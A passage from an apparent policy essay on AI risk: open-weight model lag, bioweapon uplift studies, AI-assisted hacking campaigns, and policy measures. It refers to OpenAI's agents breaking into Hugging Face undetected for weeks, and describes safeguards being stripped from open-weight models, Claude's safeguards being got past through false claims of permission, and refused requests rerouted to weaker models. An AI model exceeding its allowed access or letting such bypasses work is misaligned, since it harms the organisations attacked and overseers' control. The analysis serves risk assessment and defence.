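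Poor engineering isn't a very reassuring explanation, because an intelligence explosion would take place inside companies that make such mistakes. One of the world's best-funded AI developers missed this activity for weeks while people were still running the research. A company moving ten times as fast would have more chances to make similar mistakes and less time to notice them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the incident was a major warning shot and might be the last. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers don't expect better security controls alone to prevent a repeat.

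Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, put the chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe at close to zero in November, according to Exame. His business depends on people sharing AI models freely, but he has seen more of the incident than most optimists.

### What could slow the harm

Even an AI far more capable than any scientist would have to wait for cells to grow and for factories to produce specialised materials, and it might need a regulator's permission. GovAI accepts that such delays could keep superhuman AI from speeding up technological progress very much. Society would also have more time to respond if only narrow abilities, such as mathematics and hacking, became superhuman at first.

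These delays help most against new physical weapons and much less against cyberattacks or the sabotage of a successor AI's training, neither of which needs a factory. Institutions can also slow defenders more than attackers, since a vaccine maker has to satisfy regulators whom a terrorist can ignore.

AI could speed up safety research too. In one early example cited by GovAI, AI systems working on their own found better solutions to an AI safety research problem than human experts had. If safety research accelerated as much as everything else, faster progress wouldn't necessarily be more dangerous. But it will probably accelerate less, because a developer can quickly measure whether a change raised a model's test scores, but not whether the model is hiding something. An AI system that was itself hiding something would also be a poor choice for checking other models. And safety research needs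 chips, which a company racing its rivals may prefer to use to make its next model more capable.

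## How open-weight models could help rogue actors build weapons

The proliferation story doesn't depend on AI progress speeding up. Progress could continue at its present rate, or even slow down, as long as developers keep publishing capable models. The argument has five premises:

1. Open-weight models soon match closed ones.
2. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are public.
3. Safeguards on a downloaded model don't bind the person who runs it.
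4. Some people want to kill on a large scale and lack only the skill.
5. AI supplies that skill.

If all of these premises hold, someone who could not have built a weapon before will eventually build one. The premises about software are well supported. Most of the doubt is about the last two, which concern people and laboratories.

*AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, an essay from February 2026, criticises Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, for publishing a long essay on the dangers of AI without mentioning open models. Most of the defences he proposed, such as trained refusals, filters and turning away dangerous customers, work only while the developer keeps the weights private. The critique still calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and opposes regulating it today.

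### The open-weight lag

The open-weight lag is the time between a closed model reaching a capability and an open-weight model matching it. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an average of about three months in October 2025. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January at four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July 2026. The paper covers only hacking. The leading open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It matched closed models four months older on short tests of particular skills, and one nearly seven months older on a long simulated attack. The lag had been 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

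AISI's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model's general ability was close to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier.

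Two newer estimates of the lag differ. In October, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry) applied a hacking version of Epoch AI's index to GLM-5.3. In December, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) used a general index from the firm Artificial Analysis and found the shortest lag of the year.

| Source | Date | What it covers | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
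| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General ability | Average of the best | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General ability | Average of the best | 4 months |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | May 2026 | General ability | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI | July 2026 | General ability | GLM-5.2 | About 6 months (author's arithmetic) |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | October 2026 | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
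| Raschka | December 2026 | General ability | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 days at release |

By 3 December the gap for Kimi K3.1 Pro had grown to 93 days because a month had passed without a better open-weight release. Raschka compares it only with closed models that the public could use, so the gap to laboratories' unreleased models was probably longer. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind at release.

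Some of the disagreement probably comes from the choice of tests. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, whether or not they mean to. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 on coding, but on a private software test built by CAISI, it scored well below the older Opus 4.6. *How far behind are open models?*, a post on LessWrong, estimates that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would be enough to explain the difference between Epoch AI's estimate of four months and CAISI's estimate of eight, though the match may be a coincidence.

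Measuring the lag in months can also obscure a large difference in ability. Closed models improved sharply at hacking in April 2026. In July, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) jointly tested how far Kimi K3, then the newest Chinese contender, could get in a simulated attack on a company network. On average it reached step 17 of 32, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5.

None of these figures covers biology, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other fields from its hacking results. The nearest evidence is old, dating from August 2025, when OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge, according to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026).

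The proliferation argument holds even if the lag between closed and open-weight models is long or uncertain, because open-weight models can become dangerous without catching up with the frontier. The lag is how long everyone has to prepare after a closed model first reaches a dangerous level. Six months is long enough to repair a lot of software but much too short to build vaccine factories.

This conclusion would not hold if the frontier moved so fast that open-weight models stopped mattering. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the forecast *AI 2027*, argues for this possibility in an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*. He accepts that a small laboratory might publish a dangerous model in 2028, but he expects that by then an "army of superintelligences" would probably find any terrorists who used it. The essay argues that this would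 require worldwide surveillance of AI users within about two years, which hardly anyone in the field will advocate in public. It adds that AI is already starting to help with biological weapons, while there are no signs yet of superintelligences that could police its use. This is a good reply, and Kokotajlo's argument also needs an intelligence explosion to remove the weapons risk, so it offers nothing to people who doubt that there will be one.

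### Why nobody can recall a release

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer can't get the copies back. A licence that forbids harmful uses does little to prevent them. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used in Chinese military work although the licence prohibited it. A licence is even less likely to deter someone planning mass murder.

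Most people use large open-weight models through hosting companies, and a government could order those companies to stop offering a particular model. That would stop casual users, but not someone who had kept a copy and could rent the chips to run it.

A published model can also become more dangerous over time. Hanna Foerster, a computer scientist at Cambridge, says in *China's open AI models are testing America's approach to AI safety* (Hall) that much of the danger lies in the harness, the software around a model that lets it act on its own. A developer can test a model only with the harnesses that exist at the time, but users can keep building better ones for years. So a developer deciding whether to publish has to guess what people will later be able to do with the model, and cannot correct a bad guess.

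This permanence is also part of why open weights are valuable. A hospital can run a model on its own machines without sending patient records to anyone, and the supplier can't change or withdraw the hospital's copy. Some safety research, including some of AISI's, requires access to the weights.

### Safeguards on a downloaded model

Hardly anyone disputes that people who run a model on their own hardware can get past its safeguards. CAISI considers this true of open-weight models in general, however well a particular model resists attempts to trick it.

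Closed models' safeguards also fail, so it is hard to say how much protection is lost when a developer releases a model's weights. Amodei himself says that users can trick every model into misbehaving, which is why Anthropic adds a separate filter for biological weapons. But the developer of a closed model can also see how customers use it. If someone spends months asking about dangerous pathogens, the company has a record and can close the account or call the police. For a long project, this risk of getting caught may be a stronger protection than refusals.

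Safeguards also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, the commercial American models it tried first refused to analyse some of the malicious code, so it turned to an open-weight Chinese model, Hall reports. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can then stop millions. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, because hospitals can't change their tactics within a week as ransomware gangs can.

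Both have a point about software, but the defensive case for open weights is weaker in biology. A vaccine maker is a known company that can ask the developer of a closed model for special access, and its delays come mostly from trials and manufacturing rather than a chatbot's refusals.

### An attack as a chain of stages

Whether AI makes an attack likelier depends on which part of the work it makes easier. A simple way to see this is to treat an attack as five stages, all of which have to succeed:

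overall chance = intent × planning × materials × production × release

Each term is the chance of getting through that stage after succeeding at the ones before it. The numbers in this table are invented for one imaginary group.

| Stage | Invented chance of success | Most that perfect help at this stage could multiply the overall chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Intent: the group stays committed to mass killing | 0.8 | 1.25 |
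| Planning: it chooses a workable plan | 0.8 | 1.25 |
| Materials: it gets what it needs without anyone stopping it | 0.5 | 2 |
| Production: it makes a working weapon | 0.01 | 100 |
| Release: the weapon does what the group wants | 0.5 | 2 |
| All five | 0.0016 | |

The group has a 0.16 percent chance of success, or 1 in 625. If AI raised the chance of success at planning from 0.8 to 1, the overall chance would rise to 0.2 percent. That is 1.25 times as high, and it is the most that any AI could add by helping with planning. The chance of success at production is 0.01, so perfect help there would increase the overall chance a hundredfold. Raising production only to 0.05 would multiply the overall chance by five, as much as perfect help with planning, materials and release combined.

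So a mediocre model that helps with production might add much more risk than one that is brilliant at planning attacks. Impressive answers to exam questions are poor evidence of how much risk a model adds unless we know which stage they help with.

A stage with a 0.01 chance of success has room to improve, but good advice may barely help if the chance is low because the group lacks hands-on skill or can't get the equipment.

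The model is also too simple because a group that fails at production can try again. With a 1 percent chance of success per try, 50 tries would give it about a 40 percent chance of succeeding at least once, if the tries were independent. They probably aren't, because people who don't understand a mistake tend to repeat it. An AI that could explain what went wrong might therefore help more on the tenth try than on the first.

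Modest gains at several stages also multiply. If AI made rogue actors 1.5 times as likely to obtain the materials, three times as likely to produce the weapon and 1.5 times as likely to release it successfully, their overall chance of success would be almost seven times as high.

The same arithmetic helps defenders. If suppliers screened orders well enough to cut the chance of success at the materials stage from 0.5 to 0.05, they would cancel a tenfold gain at the production stage. Layered defences, such as the strategy in RAND's *Biosecurity in the AI Era* (2026), rely on this reasoning. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* lists the layers as restricting access, screening for ingredients, detecting misuse, and deterrence and response. Most of these would still work after a dangerous model became public.

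### More people trying

The number of attempts matters as much as the chance that each one succeeds. If each group had the invented 0.16 percent chance of success, ten independent groups would have about a 1.6 percent chance of at least one success, and a hundred groups about 15 percent. AI could therefore raise the risk without making any group more capable, by leading more people to believe the project was feasible and attempt it.

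Open weights matter here because anyone can start an attempt and nobody tracks how many are made. The cost of the model isn't much of a barrier either. AISI estimated that one long simulated network attack cost $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 with two closed Claude models. A price that low could lead to many more hacking attempts, because the model carries out most of the attack. A biological attempt still takes months in a laboratory, so cheap AI lowers its total cost much less.

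People who try to build a weapon only because open-weight models are available would probably be less able than those who would have tried anyway, so ten times as many attempts needn't mean ten times the risk. More attempts also give the police more chances to notice one. But even a failed attempt could kill people nearby.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo is the best historical test of the idea that would-be mass killers lack only skill. The cult had thousands of members, assets worth hundreds of millions of dollars, its own laboratories and several trained scientists. It spent years on biological weapons and tried to use them more than once, but as far as anyone knows, those attacks killed nobody. Its nerve agent killed eight people in Matsumoto in 1994, the year before the Tokyo subway attack. The cult had hoped to kill far more people.

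Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Aum was strong on most of them. It didn't lack money or commitment, so a lack of know-how is an obvious possible explanation for its failures with biological weapons. If so, a patient expert adviser available at any hour might have made Aum much more dangerous.

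The other reading of Aum's failure is that AI would not have helped much. Aum had people with scientific degrees, but they seem to have lacked experience of this particular work, which is hard to get from text. A chatbot also could not have fixed the group's management. Members worked in secret for a leader who rewarded loyalty, and they rushed the Tokyo attack because they expected a police raid.

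Both readings have some truth, but one case isn't enough to tell how much. Aum is evidence against the word "only" in the premise, since skill was a real obstacle but not the sole one. The case is also old, and Amodei believes advances in molecular biology have since made biological weapons much easier to build, especially by making materials easier to get. If he is right, skill is now a larger share of the remaining obstacles.

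Amodei worries more about unskilled individuals than about organisations like Aum, because an AI tutor would make the most difference to them. He describes most individual attackers as disturbed, unpredictable and irrational. Those traits may also leave them unable to keep up months of careful laboratory work. The most worrying individual would be someone who never trained as a biologist but is determined and methodical enough to finish the project. Such people exist in other kinds of crime, but nobody knows how many want to start an epidemic.

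### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much using AI increases a person's chance of completing a harmful task. It depends on the person as much as on the model. An experienced virologist might gain little from a chatbot because he already knows what it would tell him. A complete beginner might learn a lot and still fail. The largest uplift may go to people in between, such as someone with a biology degree but no experience with viruses.

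Models have the knowledge. In AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, they outperformed PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions and solving laboratory problems. But only trials with real people can measure the gap between answering questions about an experiment and carrying it out. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* reports no public evidence that an AI agent has ever started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one. The danger it describes is AI removing many small obstacles for a person who already means harm.

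Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and models make possible. It can be small even when uplift is large. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a group has a 1 percent chance of completing production with textbooks and a search engine, and a 3 percent chance with the open-weight models already available. If a new model raises this to 3.5 percent, its uplift is 3.5 times compared with having no AI, but the marginal risk of publishing it is only half a percentage point.

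The best argument for publishing most models is that doing so may add little risk. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubts that America can contain the danger by restricting its own developers, because attackers could get comparable models elsewhere. In August, seven of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were open-weight and Chinese, according to Hall. If the added risk is close to zero, the ordinary benefits of openness can easily outweigh it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* stresses competition. Any company with servers can offer an open-weight model, which pushes the price down towards the cost of computing. Stoica also objects to leaving the most powerful systems in the hands of a few firms, a reasonable worry for anyone who takes the risk of unchecked power seriously.

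The argument gets weaker each time developers use it. If each new release raises an attacker's chances by a fifth over the one before, every developer can truthfully call its own contribution small, but after ten releases the chances are more than six times as high. Someone has to track the total increase as well as the increase from each release, and it isn't obvious whose job that is.

The choice of baseline can also mislead. *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*, published by OpenAI in August 2025, reported that even a version of gpt-oss made as dangerous as possible did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3. This was reassuring about ability, because o3 itself fell below OpenAI's "high" threshold for biology. But o3 came with filters and monitoring that a downloaded copy of gpt-oss lacks, and a slightly weaker model without safeguards could add more risk than a stronger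 one with them. A better baseline for an open release is what people can already download, plus what they can reliably get out of closed models.

Özcan and colleagues noted in July 2025 that nobody had yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but they warned against taking this as proof of safety. Their warning is fair, since the models of 2025 may have been too weak to enable such misuse. Still, its absence is evidence against any claim that those early releases armed large numbers of people.

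### Closed models, stolen weights and state programmes

Several other risks resemble open-weight proliferation but call for different remedies. The most similar is misuse of a closed model. The attacker goes through the same five stages, and the model may be more capable, but the developer has a chance to notice the misuse. The recipe behind the White House test tubes came from a closed model, so it isn't evidence of how much worse publishing the weights would be.

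Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can use the model without waiting for open-weight models to catch up and without the developer's monitoring. But few groups could steal the weights, and those that could have good reasons not to share them. Keeping weights unpublished doesn't prevent theft, which requires computer security. Theft creates the same risk as open release only if the thief puts the weights online.

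State weapons programmes depend less on AI for basic skill, because a government can hire scientists, build laboratories and order materials under the cover of legitimate research. But they might still benefit from it. Zhang notes that in February 2026 Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help "moderately-resourced state programs" develop weapons of mass destruction. An open-weight model would let such a programme get similar help without a foreign company monitoring it. Unlike a person working alone, though, a state has territory and leaders that other states can threaten in return.

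## What tests show about AI help with weapons

The last premise of the proliferation story is that AI supplies the skill an attacker lacks, and researchers have four main kinds of evidence about it. In knowledge tests, they ask a model questions. In red-teaming, experts play the attacker and see how much help they can get. Laboratory trials compare people with and without AI as they work with real equipment. Reports of misuse describe what users have tried to do. These are listed roughly from least to most like a real attack, and most of the evidence comes from the kinds least like one.

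Models do very well on the knowledge tests. The one large laboratory trial found no clear benefit for beginners, but it used models from 2025. Reports of misuse include some worrying cases involving biology, but no known biological attack. Hackers already use an open-weight model against real targets.

### Knowledge tests

A knowledge test is cheap to run, and researchers can repeat it on every new model. It measures what information a model can give someone who asks the right question. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, found that many of the tasks in these tests are no longer informative. Models have recently improved most on the difficult tasks, which should, in theory, matter most for real-world risk.

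A high score doesn't show that a beginner would get the same help. Experts write the questions, so the questions already contain the technical terms and relevant details. Even trained scientists can struggle outside their own field. In Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, a journalist with a PhD in neuroscience describes looking up a protein in the public database of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's tool for predicting protein shapes. She found the results very hard to follow.

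AI agents might remove some of that difficulty by operating specialised tools for the user. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that agents can already manage the initial steps, which could lower the expertise a person needs. They recommend testing separately whether agents can design anything with the tools.

### Open-weight models without their safeguards

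Researchers at RAND tested several open-weight models in 2026. Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's work on AI and biotechnology, says the models' capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models, and that removing their safeguards was trivial and cheap. But she cautions that getting information out of a model is only "one small step" on a long pathway to an attack, because an attacker still has to complete the later stages. She also says the whole pathway is very hard to test, so researchers have to rely on snapshots of parts of it.

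The nonprofit SaferAI got a similar result for GLM-5.2. The Next Web reports that the model was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, and that it refused none of the risky tasks SaferAI gave it. Claude refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish its hacking test. So a user might get more dangerous help from GLM-5.2 than from a stronger model, even without tampering with it.

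OpenAI ran an earlier and more thorough test in August 2025, before it released gpt-oss. Its researchers retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it, as a skilled attacker might. They trained it on tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web. For hacking, they used "capture the flag" exercises, in which a program has to break into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text. This is a better test than asking the released model questions, because it measures how dangerous other people could make the model. The retrained model still did worse than o3.

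That result is now mainly of historical interest. OpenAI released GPT-5 later the same month and treated its biological and chemical risk as "high", although the company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm, according to Digital Trends' *Experts find it's easy to manipulate AI chatbots*. Open-weight models have also improved a great deal, and by the summer of 2026 GLM-5.2 was close in general ability to GPT-5.2, a much newer model than o3.

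Few developers have been as careful as OpenAI was. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) proposed four standards for testing models whose weights anyone can modify, and reviewed 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four standards, and most met none.

### Expert red-teaming

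Red-teaming can reveal help that a fixed list of questions would miss. David Relman, a microbiologist at Stanford, tested a chatbot that suggested further steps in a hypothetical attack. "It was answering questions that I hadn't thought to ask it," he told the New York Times, according to SFist's *Scientists Say AI Chatbots Gave Them Advice on Creating Biological Weapons* (2026). This matters because not knowing what to ask is one of a beginner's main problems.

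But Relman could tell which answers were good, and a beginner might not be able to. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the chatbots' answers reflected public information and didn't enable real-world harm. The point about public information is a weak defence, since much of what makes a tutor useful is collecting scattered public information and explaining it. The companies may be right about real-world harm, but a conversation with an expert can't settle that, because without a comparison group nobody knows how far the same expert would have got with a search engine.

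An early RAND study, published in 2024, found that the language models of the time did not measurably change the risk of a biological attack. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, also published by RAND, Brent and McKelvey (2025) argued the opposite. Models improved between the two publications, which could explain some of the disagreement. Neither publication settles whether a person with little training could do the laboratory work.

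### The laboratory trial

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran the largest public trial of this question. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both groups could use the internet, but one had no access to AI, while the other could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the filters that normally block dangerous biology.

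For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, both groups worked on five tasks that together model how a scientist makes a virus from its genetic sequence. They used a harmless virus. Nobody taught them the techniques or gave them instructions, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four people with AI managed it, and five without.

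| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Success rate with AI, relative to without (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed the core sequence | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) | 0.79 times (0.24 to 2.62) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 times |
| Grew cells successfully, among people who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% | 1.28 times |
| A typical task, estimated afterwards from all five | | | 1.42 times (0.74 to 2.62) |

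The first row is a null result, meaning that chance could easily produce a difference this large between the groups. It doesn't show that AI made no difference. So few people finished that two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead (author's arithmetic). The interval is therefore very wide, ranging from AI cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to AI multiplying it by more than two and a half.

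The researchers had expected many more people to complete the sequence, and planned the trial assuming that 18.8 percent of the internet group and 40.4 percent of the AI group would do so. Specialists and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. With so few successes, a trial of this size had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling. An 80 percent chance of detecting a doubling would require more than 300 people in each group (author's arithmetic). So the trial is good evidence that the models of 2025 didn't turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it can't show whether they gave no help or quite a lot.

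Hong and colleagues combined the results of all five tasks and estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. They did this analysis after the main one, so it deserves less weight than a test planned in advance, and the range of uncertainty around the estimate includes no effect. But other results also suggest that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, and it succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner.

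The participants' experience suggests why high test scores led to only modest help. Both groups found YouTube more useful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows a technique better than text can. On one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong genetic sequences and materials, and a beginner would have had trouble noticing. People who used AI more didn't do better at growing cells. Over the eight weeks, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

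The trial was easier than a real weapons project in some ways, since participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain anything in secret. It was harder in other ways, since they could work for only four hours a day and couldn't study at home or ask anyone for advice. A patient attacker would have none of these restrictions, and a group could divide the work.

The models used in the trial are also old. GPT-5 became available to participants only about two weeks before the trial ended. Hong and colleagues warn that newer tools already make fewer mistakes when analysing genetic sequences, and that the trial's results may not be suitable as a worst-case estimate. Nobody seems to have published a comparable trial with 2026 models, so policymakers have almost no good measurements of what beginners can do with recent models, although they have good measurements of those models'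 knowledge.

### Anthropic's two levels

A developer can't run an eight-week trial every time it finishes a model, so it has to judge from quicker tests and expert opinion whether the model has reached a dangerous level. Anthropic defines two such levels for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it gives people with only a basic technical background significant help with known weapons. The higher one, CB-2, concerns help with novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes such as COVID-19, and the people helped might be a team that already includes experts.

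The lone attacker in the proliferation story belongs mainly to the lower level. Anthropic's most striking findings of 2026 concern more capable groups. In February it issued a warning about Claude Opus 4.6 and state weapons programmes. In its June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it wrote that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", but judged that the model had not reached CB-2. Both can be true, because a model could save an expert team a lot of time without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. But the exact boundary between the two is hard to draw, and Anthropic is judging its own product.

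Researchers can test AI help with known weapons by using a harmless substitute, as Hong and colleagues did, but they can't safely test help with novel weapons in the same way. The nearest public evidence comes from specialised biology models rather than chatbots. Brian Hie, a Stanford researcher, used an AI system called Evo to design a virus that attacks harmful bacteria. This shows that AI can help design a working virus, but not that it can design one that spreads among people. Guerra told Axios, for *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026), that "luckily most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed".

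### Misuse in biology

In September 2026, Anthropic described five cases in which people had used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. All of these people were working scientists, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. Anthropic banned them but couldn't say that they intended harm. It thought the cases were evidence of what its models could do, but not proof that anyone would build a weapon with them.

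One user wanted Claude's help with a grant application for research on making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade the immune system. Such research can also help with vaccines. Singh (2026), in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, reports that the application described the researchers as civilians, although the work had links to a military research institute. Another user exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning research on bird flu. Anthropic's filters had blocked this user from its more capable models, so the user worked with weaker ones.

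Anthropic found about 35 separate research efforts that might be cause for concern in one 30-day period, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. Digital Trends, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that hundreds of people began asking ChatGPT about poisons and biological weapons after OpenAI upgraded it in the summer of 2025. Many may only have been curious.

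Reports like these provide evidence that people try to get dangerous help, which no laboratory trial can provide. We can't tell from them how much the help mattered, because nobody knows what the same scientists would have achieved without it. The scientists also aren't the beginners the proliferation story is about, and the companies choose which cases to publish.

The chikungunya case also shows how much the effectiveness of one model's safeguards depends on which other models are available. The user reached Claude through another company's platform. When Claude refused a request, the platform automatically sent it to models with weaker safeguards. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator came back under new identities.

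Anthropic found these cases by monitoring its own systems. Downloaded models are harder to monitor, as CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out, so the lack of similar reports about open-weight models is weak evidence that nobody misuses them for biology. It is still some evidence, because a supplier or the police might notice an attacker, and a successful attack would be hard to miss.

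### Misuse in hacking

The evidence on hacking is much stronger. In October 2026, the security company CrowdStrike reported that VAPOR PANDA, a Chinese-linked espionage group, had used a DeepSeek model to attack more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries within 11 days (*VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign*, 2026). The targets included foreign ministries and American defence companies, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026). CrowdStrike confirmed that the hackers had got into nine organisations and continued working inside them.

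The group ran DeepSeek and a second model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify in a harness called ARTEX. One AI agent assigned work to others, which planned and carried out the intrusions. A person chose the targets and stepped in at important decisions. The hacking techniques were mostly familiar, so the AI seems to have added speed and scale rather than new methods. Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026) had reported in August that state-affiliated groups had more than doubled their attacks since they began giving routine work to AI.

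This is misuse of an open-weight model, but it isn't clear that open weights made it possible, because the published accounts don't establish whether the group downloaded DeepSeek's model or used it as an online service. According to iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group*, the software's documentation suggests it can also work with models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The group is also a state-linked espionage group rather than a rogue actor, and such groups could hack governments long before they had AI.

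Some evidence concerns less capable attackers. iTnews reports that a lone individual in China was probably behind earlier ARTEX attacks on South Korean financial institutions, and that criminal extortion gangs use the software too. CrowdStrike studied four other hacking groups active between May and August. Two of them showed less technical skill but still broke into several targets, according to Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED.

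Those four groups mostly used Claude, a closed model, but also used DeepSeek. They often got past the safeguards by claiming they had permission to test the systems they were attacking. Keeping Claude's weights closed did not stop them, which weakens the case that open release is the main source of danger in hacking.

A Google researcher told iTnews that there was no evidence yet of hacking without any human involvement. This claim can only be true of deliberate attackers, given what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face in July.

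### Why the hacking evidence doesn't transfer to biology

An AI agent can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, because the work consists of sending commands to computers. In biology, it mostly gives advice that a person has to follow using real cells and equipment. The chance of success then depends on the person's laboratory skill as well as the model's knowledge, but most tests don't measure that skill.

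Feedback is also far quicker in hacking. If a command fails, the agent finds out almost at once and can try something else. Google saw ARTEX carry out 27 actions in 23 seconds. Biology experiments are much slower, so an AI system gets far fewer chances to correct its bad advice.

Hackers also lose less when an attempt fails. CrowdStrike confirmed deeper intrusions at fewer than one in 20 of Vapor Panda's targets (author's arithmetic), yet the campaign was worthwhile for the spies, who could fail at one ministry and try the next. A group building a biological weapon has to complete every stage of the same project, and each new attempt takes time and materials, including synthetic DNA that a supplier might refuse to sell.

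More people are also willing to carry out cyberattacks than biological attacks. Thousands already hack for money or for governments, so a better hacking tool would have users immediately. Very few people want to start an epidemic. Transformer points out that American universities produce nearly 10,000 PhDs in biology and biomedicine every year, yet biological attacks remain extremely rare. Most people with the skill don't want to use it this way, but we can't infer from this how many people want to start an epidemic and lack the skill.

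Some of the hacking evidence also applies to biology. Hackers adopt AI quickly when it is useful, get round safeguards, and switch between open and closed models as it suits them. There is no obvious reason for would-be biological attackers to behave differently once a model can really help them. Ding and Anderson report for Bloomberg that Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, expects models to become capable of harm in biology "soon". Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of recent models before releasing them. Developers could try the same with biology, and it might last longer than trained refusals, because an attacker would have to teach the model what it lacks.

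Biology could also become more like hacking if an AI agent could order experiments, read the results and try again without relying on a beginner to do the lab work. Attackers can already pay outside laboratories to do parts of the work, and Hong and colleagues mention the possibility of connecting AI to tools that automate laboratory procedures. A trial in which beginners do the lab work themselves wouldn't detect this change.

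## What each risk asks of policymakers, and where the demands conflict

An intelligence explosion would happen inside a laboratory, so most measures against it concern what a developer does before releasing a model. Weapons proliferation happens after a model leaves the laboratory, so the measures against it concern publication, theft and the supplies an attacker needs. Some measures reduce both risks, but others reduce one and increase the other, usually because they keep powerful AI in fewer hands or give slower developers time to catch up.

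### Reporting on automated AI research

Governments know little about how much AI already contributes to AI research, because developers use their best systems internally first. GovAI recommends that developers report a standard set of figures to governments and outside auditors. These would include how a company divides its research budget between people, experiments and AI systems that do research, what share of research contributions comes from AI, and how fast algorithms are becoming more efficient. Companies would also report how they decide whether to give an AI system a larger role in research, how people oversee it, and what has gone wrong. The budget figures might be the most useful, since current estimates of r depend on counts of published papers and rough figures for OpenAI's spending.

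The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, is less sure that slowing AI would do more good than harm. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues therefore recommend measures that would be cheap or useful even if automated research turned out to be harmless. They want companies to publish more about how AI progress works, but voluntarily. They would require disclosure only about risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a model should behave.

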